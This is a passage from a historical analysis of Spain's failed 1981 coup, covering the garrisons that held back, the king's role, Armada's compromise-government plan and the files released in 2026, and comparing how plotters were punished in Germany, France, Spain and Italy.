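Almost all the captains general had joined Franco's revolt in 1936 and later fought alongside the Germans in the Soviet Union, so their past does not explain why they divided in 1981. Muñoz Bolaños thinks it helps explain why the coup's sympathisers held back, since they knew that a divided army could end up fighting itself, as it had in 1936. The same fear had kept the generals in Berlin from defending the government in 1920, but in Spain it hurt the plotters because they needed other units to act.

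### Valladolid

Campano learned about the assault at about 6:25, when a friend in Madrid rang his wife and told her to turn on the radio. Milans soon called and told him to declare a state of war. Campano then shut himself in his office with his chief of staff, Colonel Gómez Rico, and his legal officer, Colonel Peña. The meeting looked suspicious because the law required the legal officer to be present for a declaration of a state of war. Elsewhere in Valladolid, Colonel Navarro had a cavalry regiment ready to take over the city.

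Both colonels in the office opposed the plan. General Mejías, the city's military governor, joined the meeting before seven and sided with them, and Campano told Navarro to keep his men in barracks. Campano stayed in touch with Milans and urged Armada to go to Congress and become prime minister. He did not telephone Valladolid's Socialist mayor until after one in the morning, when Armada had failed.

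This is Muñoz Bolaños's reconstruction, and neither general mentioned a disagreement in his statement to the investigators. Campano later told a newspaper that he and Mejías had been in constant contact and that he was no traitor. If the reconstruction is right, three officers stopped a regiment within about half an hour, well before the king contacted Campano. Muñoz Bolaños describes them as ready to obey whatever orders came from above, so their refusal depended on Gabeiras giving the right ones and was not necessarily a defence of democracy.

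### Zaragoza

Outside Madrid and Valencia, the danger was greatest in Zaragoza, where part of the Brunete division was on exercise with more than 100 tanks. When Milans rang, Elícegui replied that he first needed to find out what was happening. At about 7:30 he told Gabeiras that he would confine his troops to barracks, except for about 300 who were helping at a student sports event. Officers from the Brunete units then gathered at his headquarters and pressed their colleagues to send troops into the streets.

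At about eight the king called to say that plotters were using his name falsely. Elícegui then summoned Francisco Javier Minondo, the province's civil governor, who refused to come until Laína told him to. Minondo later told the local Civil Guard commander that the soldiers had almost hit him.

Gabeiras's formal order to stay in barracks arrived at about nine o'clock. Five minutes later, Brunete troops left their quarters near the training ground. Pascual Galmés, a former commander of the division, rang from Barcelona to ask about them. Elícegui said the troops had no ammunition and nothing was going on. Minondo and the Civil Guard asked the regional air force commander to help stop the troops, but he only asked to be kept informed.

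At about 9:30 the troops went back. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that they may have turned around because no other region except Valencia had sent troops out, or because Armada's plan to become prime minister had resumed. Nobody involved has explained why they turned back.

At the military academy on the edge of the city, General Luis Pinilla, a firm democrat, feared that officers who favoured the coup would remove him. His director of studies had already alerted supporters in case they needed to remove him. Nothing happened, and that same night Pinilla let some of the academy's bandsmen go into town to play in a light opera.

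When the king spoke on television, shortly after one in the morning, Milans was the only captain general with troops in the streets. The broadcast therefore cannot explain why the other garrisons held back that evening, though the king's earlier telephone calls may have helped restrain them.

### The men inside Congress

In February 2026, Spain's government published 153 documents about the coup. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that these are about a quarter of the material the government had located, and that the full court record remains closed. The new files are most useful on the people who helped Tejero.

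Agents of CESID, the intelligence service, got into Congress during the night and spoke to the Civil Guards there. They quickly found that only a minority were committed to the coup and that the others had been deceived. By deceiving most of his men, Tejero filled the building without giving them a chance to refuse beforehand, but he probably also left himself with a force that would not hold out for long once it understood the situation. On the morning of 24 February some of the guards climbed out of the windows and surrendered.

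Six members of CESID's special operations unit helped the coup or knew about it in advance. According to an internal CESID report, Captain García Almenta gave three junior members radios and vehicles to support the column on its way to Congress. The next day, in "Operation Mister", the unit tried to invent an innocent explanation for its movements. Orain's *Declassified documents indicate that six CESID agents were involved in the O23* (2026) names García Almenta, Captain Gómez Iglesias, a sergeant and two corporals.

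Ara counts the unit's commander, Major José Luis Cortina, as the sixth. The report found signs that he might have known beforehand but no proof. Tejero testified that he met Cortina three days before the assault, which Cortina denied.

CESID was investigating itself, so it had a motive to blame one semi-independent unit. Another of its reports emphasises how well everyone else behaved, including the agents who surrounded Congress to keep reinforcements out. Still, the files show that some of the people whose job was to warn the government were helping Tejero. A government that counts on officials to refuse unlawful orders also needs advance warning, which the police provided in Paris in 1961.

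### The surrender

By about 4:30 in the morning Milans had withdrawn his troops from the streets of Valencia. At six he issued a statement saying he had meant to serve Spain under the king's command. Tejero was now almost alone. Catalan News reports that in calls the Civil Guard intercepted that day, his wife and daughter complained that the others had backed down and abandoned him. The calls are good evidence of what Tejero had expected from the army, but not of what its commanders had promised him.

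Tejero surrendered around midday on 24 February. According to the Spanish press report *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas*, the document he signed before leaving Congress cleared his lieutenants on the grounds that they had only obeyed orders.

### What the public did

Most Spaniards stayed at home that night and listened to the radio. Ara's *February 23* explains that people call it the "night of the transistors" because the private station Cadena SER kept broadcasting sound after Tejero's men ordered the microphones off. Listeners could follow events but did not know how far the coup would spread, and few went out to oppose it.

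The king later told an interviewer that members of Comisiones Obreras, one of the main trade unions, had telephoned him several times before his broadcast. They said they were burning their files and taking to the hills, and he told them he had the matter under control. The story flatters the king, but if it is true, these trade unionists were preparing to escape repression, not to call a strike. Some workers did stop work. Allende (2026), in *Cantabria en los papeles desclasificados del 23F*, describes police files from Cantabria, in northern Spain, that first report "normality" and later union walkouts. The huge demonstrations for democracy took place on 27 February, three days after Tejero surrendered.

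Mass noncooperation did not defeat Tejero's coup, which began in the evening and ended at lunchtime the next day, before the plotters had formed a government that clerks and railway workers could refuse to serve. In Berlin, the strike became national on the third day, when Kapp was trying to run a government. Spaniards might also have gone on strike if the occupation of Congress had lasted until later that week.

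Spaniards may have helped slightly to defeat the coup by staying at home. Milans and the Brunete officers needed disorder to justify putting troops on the streets, and the cities were quiet.

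## The king, General Armada and the plan for a compromise government

Tejero wanted a military junta. General Alfonso Armada, who was in touch with him through Milans, planned a soft coup on a French model. He wanted the captive deputies to elect a coalition government with himself as prime minister and Socialists and Communists in the cabinet. Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2012), in *23 de febrero de 1981*, writes that Armada saw himself as a Spanish de Gaulle, and the scheme was called Operation De Gaulle.

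### The king's former secretary

Armada had been a tutor to the young Juan Carlos and ran his household office from 1965. He lost the post in October 1977, and many people saw Prime Minister Suárez's influence in the decision, according to *Historia de una ambición*, a press profile that draws on the prosecutor's indictment.

Muñoz Bolaños (2016), in *«Manipulada y culpabilizada». La prensa de extrema derecha y la solución Armada*, traces the plan to conservative businessmen and politicians who had wanted to replace Suárez since 1977 and settled on Armada in late 1979. Their government would include every major party except the regional nationalists, and was meant to reduce the regions' powers, end terrorism and deal with the economic crisis. Parliament could remove Suárez through a censure motion and elect Armada legally, or an emergency could force the party leaders to accept him. The planners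 preferred the legal route.

The king knew about that version. In October 1980 Armada sent a report to the palace through his successor as secretary, General Sabino Fernández Campo. *El desenlace del 23-F a través de la teoría de juegos* (Pinilla García, 2025) quotes an interview in which Fernández Campo recalled that the report proposed a cabinet from all parties, with the Socialist leader Felipe González as deputy prime minister. A neutral figure would lead it, perhaps a professor, a historian or a general. The same month Armada suggested something similar over lunch to two Socialist deputies.

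Suárez resigned in January 1981, before Armada could have him removed. Armada pressed the king to nominate him as the next prime minister, but the king nominated Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo, the governing party's choice. Armada then pursued the second route, which he had already been working on with Milans.

### How the plan was meant to work

Under Spain's constitution the king proposes a prime minister and Congress votes. Armada needed both to cooperate, so the plan had the following steps:

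1. Tejero would seize Congress, and Milans and the Brunete division would put troops on the streets.
2. Armada would go to the Zarzuela Palace, the king's residence, and persuade him to accept what had happened.
3. From the palace he would send out orders that commanders would take to be the king's.
4. He would go to Congress, clear Tejero's men from the chamber and offer the deputies a government under himself.
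5. The deputies would vote for it, and Spain would have a new prime minister by an apparently legal procedure.

This version largely follows the Supreme Court's 1983 judgment, which Armada disputed. According to the Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 332/1984* (1984), he complained that the Supreme Court had added guesses to the facts established at his trial, and that other people had used his name. The Supreme Court accused him of a double game in which he would become prime minister if the coup succeeded, or be the man who had offered the rebels a plane out of the country if it failed.

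Almost every step depended on people believing that the king approved. Milans outranked Armada, but Muñoz Bolaños says that when Armada asked Milans to take control of the other plots, Milans treated the request as an order from the king. Tejero testified that Armada met him two days before the assault and told him to enter Congress in the king's name. The courts did not accept that the meeting had taken place. Pinilla García finds Tejero credible because Tejero said Major Cortina had arranged the meeting, and the flat he named belonged to a business associate of Cortina's.

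The plotters also had a precedent from 1923, when King Alfonso XIII, Juan Carlos's grandfather, accepted General Miguel Primo de Rivera's coup. Belda Pérez-Pedrero thinks the rebels could win quickly only if Juan Carlos did the same, either by proposing Armada to Congress or by endorsing the new situation.

### The palace turns Armada away

When Tejero entered Congress, Armada was at army headquarters with General Gabeiras. At about seven the king rang Gabeiras and asked to speak to Armada, who said he had authorised nobody to use his name. Armada offered to come to the palace and explain what was happening, but the king refused.

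Half an hour later General Juste, who commanded the Brunete division, telephoned headquarters because his officers were invoking Armada's name. Armada was in the office of a loyal superior and had to disown them. If he had taken that call at the palace, he could have told Juste that the king wanted the division in Madrid. Belda Pérez-Pedrero gives Fernández Campo much of the credit for keeping Armada away from the palace during the first two hours.

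Armada then turned to the deputies. He told other generals that the commands in Seville, Barcelona, Zaragoza and Valladolid supported Milans, although none of them had sent troops into its cities, and argued that only a government under him could end the crisis. He asked for a copy of the constitution, looked through it and declared the idea constitutional. Gabeiras rejected it but suggested that they pretend to offer it to Tejero to get the hostages out. Armada replied that he had never lied to anyone and would not start with Tejero.

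In the end the palace and the chiefs of staff let Armada ask the hostage deputies to elect him, although they already distrusted him. Fernández Campo later said that he had feared a massacre if the palace stopped Armada from going, so he told him to go on his own account and not in the king's name. The chiefs of staff authorised Armada to offer the rebels a plane and, as a private proposal, to put his government to the deputies. Pinilla García goes a little far in calling the palace's answer tacit royal backing, because the palace refused to lend Armada the king's name, which was what he most needed.

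### Tejero refuses

Armada entered Congress shortly before midnight and ordered Tejero to take his men out of the chamber so that he could address the deputies. Tejero asked who would be in the government, and Armada mentioned the Socialists Felipe González and Enrique Múgica and the Communist Jordi Solé Tura. Tejero answered that this was not what they had agreed and that he had not stormed Congress for it. Two of his captains escorted Armada out.

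Milans had taken over Tejero's plan in January without telling him that Armada's cabinet would include the left. Muñoz Bolaños considers this decisive for the coup's failure. Tejero would never have helped if he had known, so the plotters had to deceive him to seize Congress. Armada then needed Tejero to let him into the chamber, and had to tell him who would be in the government.

One of the plotters refused the plan because it preserved too much of democracy. Belda Pérez-Pedrero also argues that the coup failed quickly partly because the plotters gave the most conspicuous job to their most extreme member.

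Pinilla García tries to measure how much difference Tejero's refusal made. He asks whether three camps (the hardliners, Armada, and the constitutional parties with the king) accept a single-party government, a broad coalition, the king and the constitution. An undecided camp counts as agreeing with either answer. A coalition led by Armada within the constitution matches the hardliners on three points and the other two camps on all four, for a total of 11. He then subtracts the average difference between the camps' totals, (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, which gives a score of about 10.3 out of 12. Tejero's refusal moves the hardliners from undecided to opposed on a coalition, which lowers the score to roughly 9.

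The method shows how a plan can depend on one camp remaining uninformed, but the scores reflect the answers Pinilla García supplied. The actual result, a single-party government under Calvo-Sotelo, had one of the lowest scores.

No one can know whether the deputies would have accepted Armada. Some had been discussing broader coalitions for months, but that was before Tejero's men fired over their heads and Tejero tried to trip General Gutiérrez Mellado, the deputy prime minister.

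### The king's night by the clock

The files released in February 2026 added some detail to the timetable. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) describes one of them, an unsigned, almost hour-by-hour account. The table combines this account with Fernández Campo's notes, the indictment and the work of Pinilla García and Belda Pérez-Pedrero.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
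| 6:22 pm | The king hears the assault on the radio, where he has been following the vote |
| About 7 pm | He speaks to Armada and refuses to receive him |
| 8 to 9 pm | He confirms his decision to send a written order to the captains general |
| 10:30 pm | He records his television message |
| 10:35 pm | The written order to maintain constitutional order goes to all the captains general |
| Shortly before midnight | Armada enters Congress |
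| 1:10 am | Armada reports that he has failed |
| About 1:20 am | Spanish television broadcasts the king's message |
| About 5 am | Milans cancels his emergency decree |

The king also spoke to Milans. According to Diari Catalunya's *Declassified 23F documents reveal split between King Juan Carlos I*, he warned Milans that the coup was an attack on the Crown and ordered him to withdraw his troops immediately.

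In the broadcast, the king said he had ordered the civil authorities and the chiefs of staff to take all necessary measures to maintain constitutional order. He added that the Crown could not tolerate attempts to interrupt the democratic process by force.

### The seven-hour gap

The king was free all evening but did not address the country for almost seven hours. In a 2021 book that Pinilla García quotes, Muñoz Bolaños sees this silence as a sign of ambiguity. He argues that the palace held the message back until Armada had spoken to Tejero. If Tejero had heard the king defend democracy, he would have known the king had disowned him and would almost certainly have refused to let Armada in. The historian Juan Francisco Fuentes disputes this interpretation.

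Soldiers held the state broadcaster until later in the evening, which may explain part of the delay in broadcasting the king's message. But it does not explain why the message was recorded at 10:30 and broadcast only at 1:20, if Pinilla García has the recording time right. The broadcast came about ten minutes after Armada's failure, which also suggests that the palace was waiting for him.

But the palace may have waited for Armada because it feared a massacre, as Fernández Campo explained, rather than because it hoped he would become prime minister. More importantly, the captains general received a written order to uphold the constitution more than an hour before Armada entered Congress. If the king was still leaving room for an Armada government, he had already told the army not to support the rising that was supposed to produce it. The charge of ambiguity therefore applies better to what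 he told the public than to what he told his commanders.

### The calls and the broadcast

The broadcast made it impossible for anyone to go on claiming the king's support. Armada understood this and complained to Francisco Laína, the security chief, that the message had divided the army. The broadcast did not end the coup at once, and it came too late to explain why most garrisons stayed in barracks.

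The king's calls are harder to judge. In his recent memoirs, quoted in Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), Juan Carlos says that he telephoned all eleven captains general, and that half of them wanted to join the coup but would not go against him. The proportion is plausible, since General Quintana Lacaci's notes from that night list about five waverers besides Milans. The claim that loyalty to the king stopped them rests mainly on Juan Carlos's own word, because the government released no transcripts of the calls.

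Belda Pérez-Pedrero offers some support for this, noting that most of the captains general talked about obeying the king and not the government, because they took literally the constitution's description of him as supreme commander. If they had suspected that the king wanted something else, they might have been less willing to follow Gabeiras's orders. But Belda Pérez-Pedrero also objects to giving the king all the credit. The junior ministers, the chiefs of staff and the commanders who countermanded orders in the Brunete division were doing their jobs too. In Valladolid and Zaragoza, the commanders had agreed to keep most of their troops in barracks before the king contacted them.

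The king's calls and written order probably did more to stop the coup than his broadcast, and his refusal to receive Armada may have mattered as much as either. That refusal deprived the plotters of the king's authority within an hour of the assault, when commanders were still deciding what to do.

### Whether the king encouraged Armada

The official account took shape almost immediately. On 24 February 1981 an *El País* editorial, reprinted in *Anexo 1. Artículos El País 1981-2014* (2014), called the king the constitution's "most resolute and admirable" defender. The best argument for this view is that the plotters needed his consent and did not get it. He could have let Armada into the palace, proposed him to Congress or kept quiet, but he sent orders against the coup while its outcome was still uncertain.

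The novelist Javier Cercas also believes that the king stopped the coup, but he criticises him for behaving imprudently beforehand. Both can be true, since the king may have listened to the schemes of Armada, his former secretary, and encouraged him to believe that he would eventually accept them, without ever agreeing to a coup. Cercas describes the political crisis before the assault as the coup's "placenta", a term that Pinilla García borrows.

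Two other writers go further. Jesús Palacios, in *23-F: El rey y su secreto* (2011), and Pilar Urbano, in *La gran desmemoria* (2014), argue that the king instigated the operation to get rid of Suárez. There is a reasonable circumstantial case for royal encouragement:

- The king had known about the proposal for a coalition under a neutral figure since October 1980.
- Armada became the army's deputy chief of staff in February 1981, which brought him to Madrid just before the coup.
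- The two men met privately at the ski resort of Baqueira 17 days before the assault.
- Milans testified that Armada had promised him the king knew about the plot. Ara's *Anatomy of a declassification* (2026), by a reporter who covered the trial, recalls Milans insulting and threatening Armada in court, as if he felt deceived.
- The palace let Armada go to Congress and broadcast the king's message only after he had failed.

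Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The October 1980 report described a censure motion, which is legal, and did not mention soldiers seizing parliament. Pinilla García attributes Armada's promotion to the king but says no evidence shows whether the king wanted to help the plan or to console Armada after dropping it. Belda Pérez-Pedrero instead cites a historian who thinks the defence minister appointed Armada to protect himself in case the rumours about a new government came true. Milans's testimony about the king relied on what Armada had told him, and Armada had good reason to exaggerate.

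Tejero's testimony weakens the case that the king backed the coup. He said Armada had described the king as a fickle supporter of the operation and had planned to be at the palace from six o'clock to make sure he did not change his mind. Even by this account, the plotters were unsure of the king. Removing Suárez is also a weak motive for the king, because Suárez had resigned 25 days before the assault and the king had already nominated Calvo-Sotelo.

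Muñoz Bolaños rejects the Palacios and Urbano thesis because the documents do not support it, although he criticizes the king's conduct that night. He argues that Armada's circle planned the operation and used Tejero for it, and he rejects the common view that three separate plots collided by accident.

### What the released files add

The government declassified everything about the coup attempt in *Orden PJC/125/2026, de 24 de febrero* (BOE, 2026). It argued that Spaniards should not have to learn their history from other states, and noted that in 2012 Germany had published the record of a private conversation about the coup between its ambassador and the king.

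The remark that attracted most attention comes from a document of uncertain authorship about the plotters' mistakes. It describes the first mistake as "letting the Bourbon go free" (Juan Carlos, of the Bourbon dynasty) and treating him like a gentleman, as translated in Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026). According to the same document, one faction wanted to kill him if he refused to join a military regime. Another passage in the files accuses him of a "suicidal attempt" to form a government with the Socialists.

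These remarks are good evidence that some of the plotters regarded the king as an opponent, and they fit badly with the theory that he directed the coup. But the plotters who made them sound like hardliners, and Armada had hidden his plans from hardliners such as Tejero. They might not have known what the king had said to Armada in private, so their anger does not rule out that he had encouraged Armada earlier.

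Almost a year after the coup, CESID reported suspicions in a file less favorable to the king that he had held secret meetings with some of the main defendants, including Milans, to keep the trial from damaging the Crown. The file has no record of what anyone said. If the meetings took place, the king may have been trying to hide something, or he may have feared that the defendants would lie about him.

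*Abc* and *El Mundo* were quick to give their verdicts, and both ran the headline "The king stopped the coup" (Ara, 2026). Pinilla García's article appeared eight weeks before the release of the files, so he could not use them.

The released files have large gaps, several of which directly concern the king. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono report that a government spokesperson described the release as everything found in the ministries, but it covers only about a quarter of the material located. It contains no list of Armada's intended ministers, so it cannot show which politicians knew that he wanted them. Laína had ordered calls from Congress to be intercepted, including some to the palace and to Milans, but the files contain no trace of the recordings, which may not have survived. Details of Laína's conversations with the palace are also missing.

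The government could not release the Supreme Court's case file, because it can declassify only the executive's papers. However, the historian Muñoz Bolaños worked from copies of the investigation file, the trial record and the judgments that Tejero's defence lawyer gave him. These papers contain what the defendants and witnesses said about the king under questioning, but they are less likely to settle what he and Armada said to each other at Baqueira, where the king would probably have given any encouragement in private.

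## What happened to the plotters afterwards

The plotters' punishments ranged from nothing to almost 16 years in prison. General Lüttwitz, who had sent the troops into Berlin, spent two years abroad, came home without facing trial and successfully sued for his pension. Lieutenant Colonel Tejero did not leave prison until December 1996. Nearly all who went to prison came out well before their sentences ended.

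| Plotter | Charge | Sentence | Time served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolfgang Kapp | High treason | None | Died in custody before any trial |
| Walther von Lüttwitz | High treason | None | None |
| Traugott von Jagow, Kapp's interior minister | High treason | 5 years | Accounts differ |
| Maurice Challe and André Zeller | Leading an insurrection | 15 years | Between 5 and 6 years |
| Raoul Salan | Leading an insurrection | Death in his absence, later life in prison | About 6 years |
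| Antonio Tejero | Military rebellion | 30 years | Almost 16 years |
| Jaime Milans del Bosch | Military rebellion | 30 years | 9 years and 121 days |
| Alfonso Armada | Conspiracy, then military rebellion | 6 years, raised to 30 | At least 5 years |
| 46 people in the Borghese plot | Conspiracy | Prison terms, overturned on appeal | No final sentence |

Nobody stood trial for the Piano Solo. The Italian government dismissed General de Lorenzo in 1967 over files his secret service had kept on politicians, and he won a seat in parliament the next year.

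### Germany: one conviction

Chancellor Bauer reported the putsch leaders for high treason on the day they took Berlin. But in August 1920 the newly elected parliament passed an amnesty for everyone except the "originators and leaders". *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* (Körner 2023) explains that the main leaders were out of reach. Kapp had flown to Sweden, Lüttwitz had fled to Hungary and Ehrhardt was hiding in Bavaria. The prosecutors therefore tried three lesser figures who were still in Berlin, including Jagow, a former police chief who had joined Kapp's government.

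At the trial in December 1921, the defence argued that the treason law protected only Bismarck's constitution of 1871. The court answered that a successful revolution puts the state on a new foundation, which the law automatically protects. Jagow weakened his own lawyers' case by claiming the same right to revolution that the republic's founders had used in 1918. The court gave him the minimum sentence because he had acted from patriotism, and it dropped the case against the other two under the amnesty.

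*A Fiasco* (1921), a Reuters report in the Thames Star, described the trial over the Berlin coup attempt as a "skinsaving competition" among witnesses who feared being implicated. One of them was Erich Ludendorff, the wartime general, who had met the troops at the Brandenburg Gate and later claimed he had just been out for a walk. Prosecutors never investigated the circle of plotters around him.

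According to Körner, Jagow was too ill to begin his sentence and later received an amnesty, but German History in Documents and Images says he left prison after a few years. Kapp came back in 1922, partly because he hated being portrayed as an amateur at the trial, and died before prosecutors could charge him.

The workers who had fought the putsch in the Ruhr fared much worse than the plotters. Government troops shot many of them without trial, and the government sent Ehrhardt's brigade, which had just occupied Berlin, to help suppress them.

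Veterans of the brigade then formed the Organisation Consul, a secret group led by Ehrhardt. In August 1921 its members murdered Matthias Erzberger, who had signed the armistice of 1918. In June 1922 they murdered Walther Rathenau, by then foreign minister, who had tried to mediate between Kapp and the vice-chancellor two years earlier.

### France: severity, then two amnesties

De Gaulle used his emergency powers to create a special military court. According to the library summary of a book by Zeller and Dard (2021), the justice minister had told the prosecutor to demand the death penalty for Challe and Zeller. But the court found mitigating circumstances and sentenced each of them to 15 years. On 27 May 1961 Tribune socialiste, which wanted severe punishment, objected that the government had set up the court and picked its judges after the crime, and predicted that this would help the generals'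 supporters present them as victims.

EHRI's archive inventory *Mai - juillet 1961* lists 13 more officers whom the court tried between 5 June and 5 July. They included Major Saint Marc, who got ten years, and General Gouraud, who had changed sides repeatedly and got seven. On 11 July the court tried Salan, Jouhaud and six others in their absence and sentenced them to death. The army had already disbanded the regiment that took Algiers and two other parachute regiments that had joined the coup.

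Salan and Jouhaud were by then in hiding and leading the Secret Army Organisation (OAS), which some of their allies had founded in Madrid before the putsch. The OAS killed well over a thousand people in Algeria and France to try to prevent Algerian independence. The police caught both generals in the spring of 1962. The special court sentenced Jouhaud to death but later gave Salan, his superior, life in prison.

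De Gaulle was furious and replaced the court with another one. In October the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the order that had created the replacement. In the ruling, published by the Revue générale du droit, the judges objected to the new court's procedure and its ban on appeals. De Gaulle commuted Jouhaud's sentence the following month.

Challe and Zeller left prison in 1966, Jouhaud in 1967 and Salan in June 1968. Parliament passed a general amnesty for crimes connected with the Algerian war in July 1968. In 1982 President François Mitterrand's Socialist government proposed putting the surviving generals back on the army's reserve list. Many Socialist deputies, led by Pierre Joxe, rebelled and took the generals out of the bill. Joxe's father, Louis, had flown to Algeria in 1961 to rally the commanders for de Gaulle. The government put the generals back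 in and used a constitutional procedure to pass the bill without a vote.

### Spain: the Supreme Court intervenes

Spain tried 32 soldiers and one civilian. According to *Tejero, Milans and Armada, the coup plotters confronted in the 23-F trial* (Moldes, 2026), the military court sentenced Tejero and Milans to 30 years each in June 1982, but gave Armada only six, as a conspirator. It acquitted 11 defendants and gave eight others two years or less. It also proposed that the government cut the two longest sentences to 20 years, but both men refused (*Milans y Tejero renuncian a la conmutación de sus condenas*, Ya, 1982).

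The Spanish government thought the verdicts were too lenient and appealed. In 1983 the Supreme Court convicted 30 of the 33 defendants, raised Armada's sentence to 30 years and doubled most of the middle-ranking officers' terms.

The military court had acquitted the lieutenants who entered Congress on the grounds that they owed obedience to Tejero. The Supreme Court convicted them of military rebellion and sentenced them to a year each, as *El incidente con Gutiérrez Mellado no aumenta las penas* reports. None of them went to prison, but after the ruling an order was no longer a complete excuse, so junior officers had more reason to refuse one.

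Most of the 200 or so Civil Guards who took part never stood trial. Ara's *If we condemn them all, we will be left without an army* (2026) attributes this to the surrender agreement, in which Tejero demanded that nobody below lieutenant face charges. Captain Gómez Iglesias, one of the intelligence agents who had helped the coup, received the first pardon in 1984. Armada received his in 1988 from the government of Felipe González, whom he had wanted in his own cabinet. The grounds were Armada's health and his acceptance of the constitution.

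The government refused to pardon Tejero in 1993 but moved him to an open prison regime. Ara puts his time in prison at 13 years, starting in 1983, while Spanish News Today's *New declassified files reveal secrets of Spain's 23-F coup* gives just under 16. The second figure is right if one counts his time in custody after the assault.

Other officers went on plotting. On 2 October 1982 the authorities arrested two colonels and a lieutenant colonel, and the defence minister, Alberto Oliart, explained the arrests to parliament's standing committee (Congreso de los Diputados 1982). One of the colonels had visited Milans in prison, according to the encyclopedia article *1982 Spanish coup attempt*, and investigators found 504 pages of plans in a briefcase in the colonel's car. NZPA-Reuter's *Trial of Spanish colonels starts* reports the prosecution's claim that the plotters meant to strike on the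 eve of that month's election. "Blind obedience commandos" would have dealt with politicians, union leaders and journalists. The name suggests that the plotters had considered the risk that their men would refuse orders.

A further plot was to blow up the stand that the king, the queen and González would share at the Armed Forces parade in La Coruña on 2 June 1985. Hall (2023) names two of the men involved. Lieutenant Colonel José Crespo Cuspinera had been imprisoned for the 1982 plot. Major Ricardo Sáenz de Ynestrillas was still a serving officer, despite having been convicted with Tejero for the 1978 plot.

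### Italy: a late trial and no final convictions

Borghese fled to Spain after the press exposed his plot and died there in 1974. The secret service had been recording his followers' telephone calls since the day after the failed coup, and one of its captains had taped conversations with Borghese's deputy, Orlandini. According to the Camera dei deputati, the service gave the courts this material only in September 1974, when the defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, ordered it to. The prosecutor, Claudio Vitalone, told the court in a document quoted by l'Unità (1975) that the plotters had rebuilt the National Front and revised their strategy in the meantime. Vitalone's investigation led to charges against the head of the secret service, General Vito Miceli, whom the court later acquitted.

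In July 1978 a Rome court convicted 46 people of conspiracy over the 1970 plot but rejected the more serious charge of armed insurrection. The appeal court found that there had been no coup attempt and acquitted all 46 in November 1984. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals in 1986.

### The case that leniency invited the next attempt

Tejero's case best supports the view that light sentences encourage plotters. He received seven months and a day for the 1978 plot and stormed parliament the year after his conviction. Ludendorff, who had faced no charges over the Kapp Putsch, marched with Hitler in Munich in November 1923. In Italy, Amos Spiazzi, who said he had led troops to Milan for Borghese, came under investigation in 1974 over another alleged plot.

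Ludwig Ebermayer, Germany's chief prosecutor at the Jagow trial, thought repeated amnesties had weakened the deterrent effect of the criminal law. In the betting model from the start of this report, an officer who fears prison three times as much as he wants promotion joins a coup only if its chance of success is above 75%. If he expects an amnesty, and so fears failure only as much as he wants promotion, he joins at any chance above 50%.

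*Right-wing insurrectionists tried to topple the German government in 1920* (2025), an opinion article comparing the Kapp Putsch with the storming of the US Capitol in 2021, goes further and argues that a "blanket amnesty" led to the political violence that followed and ultimately to Hitler's rise. But the amnesty excluded leaders such as Ehrhardt, who stayed free because Bavaria's conservative authorities sheltered him. A stricter law would have achieved little unless officials had been willing to enforce it. A few more convictions in Berlin probably would not have deterred the young men who killed Erzberger and Rathenau, either. The best argument against Germany's leniency is that it left Ehrhardt free to organise them.

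### The case that it bought peace

Leniency can also help to end a coup. In Berlin, party leaders promised to work for an amnesty, which made it easier for Kapp and Lüttwitz to resign. In Madrid, Tejero's surrender agreement protected his men and freed the deputies without a police assault. Talking Points Memo's *The Difference Between the Coup Plotters Who Are Held to Account* (2025), an analysis by political scientists who collect data on coups, says that failed plotters are easier to punish than dictators because nobody has to persuade them to give up power. That is true once they are in custody, but Tejero was still holding the deputies when he negotiated.

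After the surrender, governments worried about provoking the rest of the army. Ara quotes Oliart as saying, "We will be left without an army if we condemn them all." This sounds exaggerated for a trial of 32 soldiers, but several captains general had wavered on the night of the coup. A thorough investigation could have extended to the men who commanded much of the army, and some of them might have decided they had more to lose by staying loyal.

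The French amnesties fit this argument less well. At the height of the strikes and protests of May 1968, de Gaulle visited General Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany. About two weeks later, he freed Salan. Many people suspected that the army had asked for Salan's release in return for its support, but nobody has proved it. By 1982 the army was no longer a threat, so the government cannot have restored the plotters' careers to keep it obedient.

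### Why four countries cannot settle it

Governments tend to be lenient when they fear the army, and an army they fear is also more likely to produce another plot. Lenient countries would therefore see more plots even if leniency had no effect.

The plotters' reasons for acting also changed when Algeria became independent in July 1962, because no coup could then have kept it French. It is therefore hard to judge from France's later calm whether 15-year sentences or early releases worked better. The OAS is also weak evidence against harsh sentences. Its leaders took up arms before the court sentenced them to death, although the sentences gave them less reason to surrender.

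Spain's record offers evidence both for and against the view that lenient punishment encourages further plots. The 1982 plotters were preparing their coup when the military court gave most of the 1981 defendants mild sentences, as critics of leniency would expect. But the La Coruña plot came two years after the Supreme Court had imposed 30-year terms on all three leaders of the 1981 attempt. Italy ultimately punished nobody for the Borghese plot, and no military takeover followed.

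### Evidence from other coups

*How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil's 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) cites an estimate that slightly over 60% of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 were imprisoned or executed. Talking Points Memo reports that about 40% receive relatively light punishment, which probably comes from the same estimate. By that standard, Germany was unusually lenient in 1920, while Spain was fairly strict with the people it put on trial.

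Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, measured how severely leaders punished their opponents after surviving a coup attempt and how long they then stayed in office. Autocrats who carried out harsher purges lasted longer, but democratic leaders gained no advantage from them.

This does not show that punishment is useless in democracies, because a democratic leader can crush a coup, punish everyone involved and still lose the next election. Calvo-Sotelo's party lost heavily in October 1982, after his government had appealed for tougher sentences. A better test would count later coup attempts against the same democracy, whoever was in office. Among autocracies, the result could also arise partly because secure rulers find it easier to purge people.

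*Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (2016) looked at non-democracies between 1969 and 2003 and found that purges of senior officers were associated with less renewed civil conflict. This also suggests that removing officers can make a regime safer, but the study covered countries recovering from civil war and measured a return to fighting rather than new coups.

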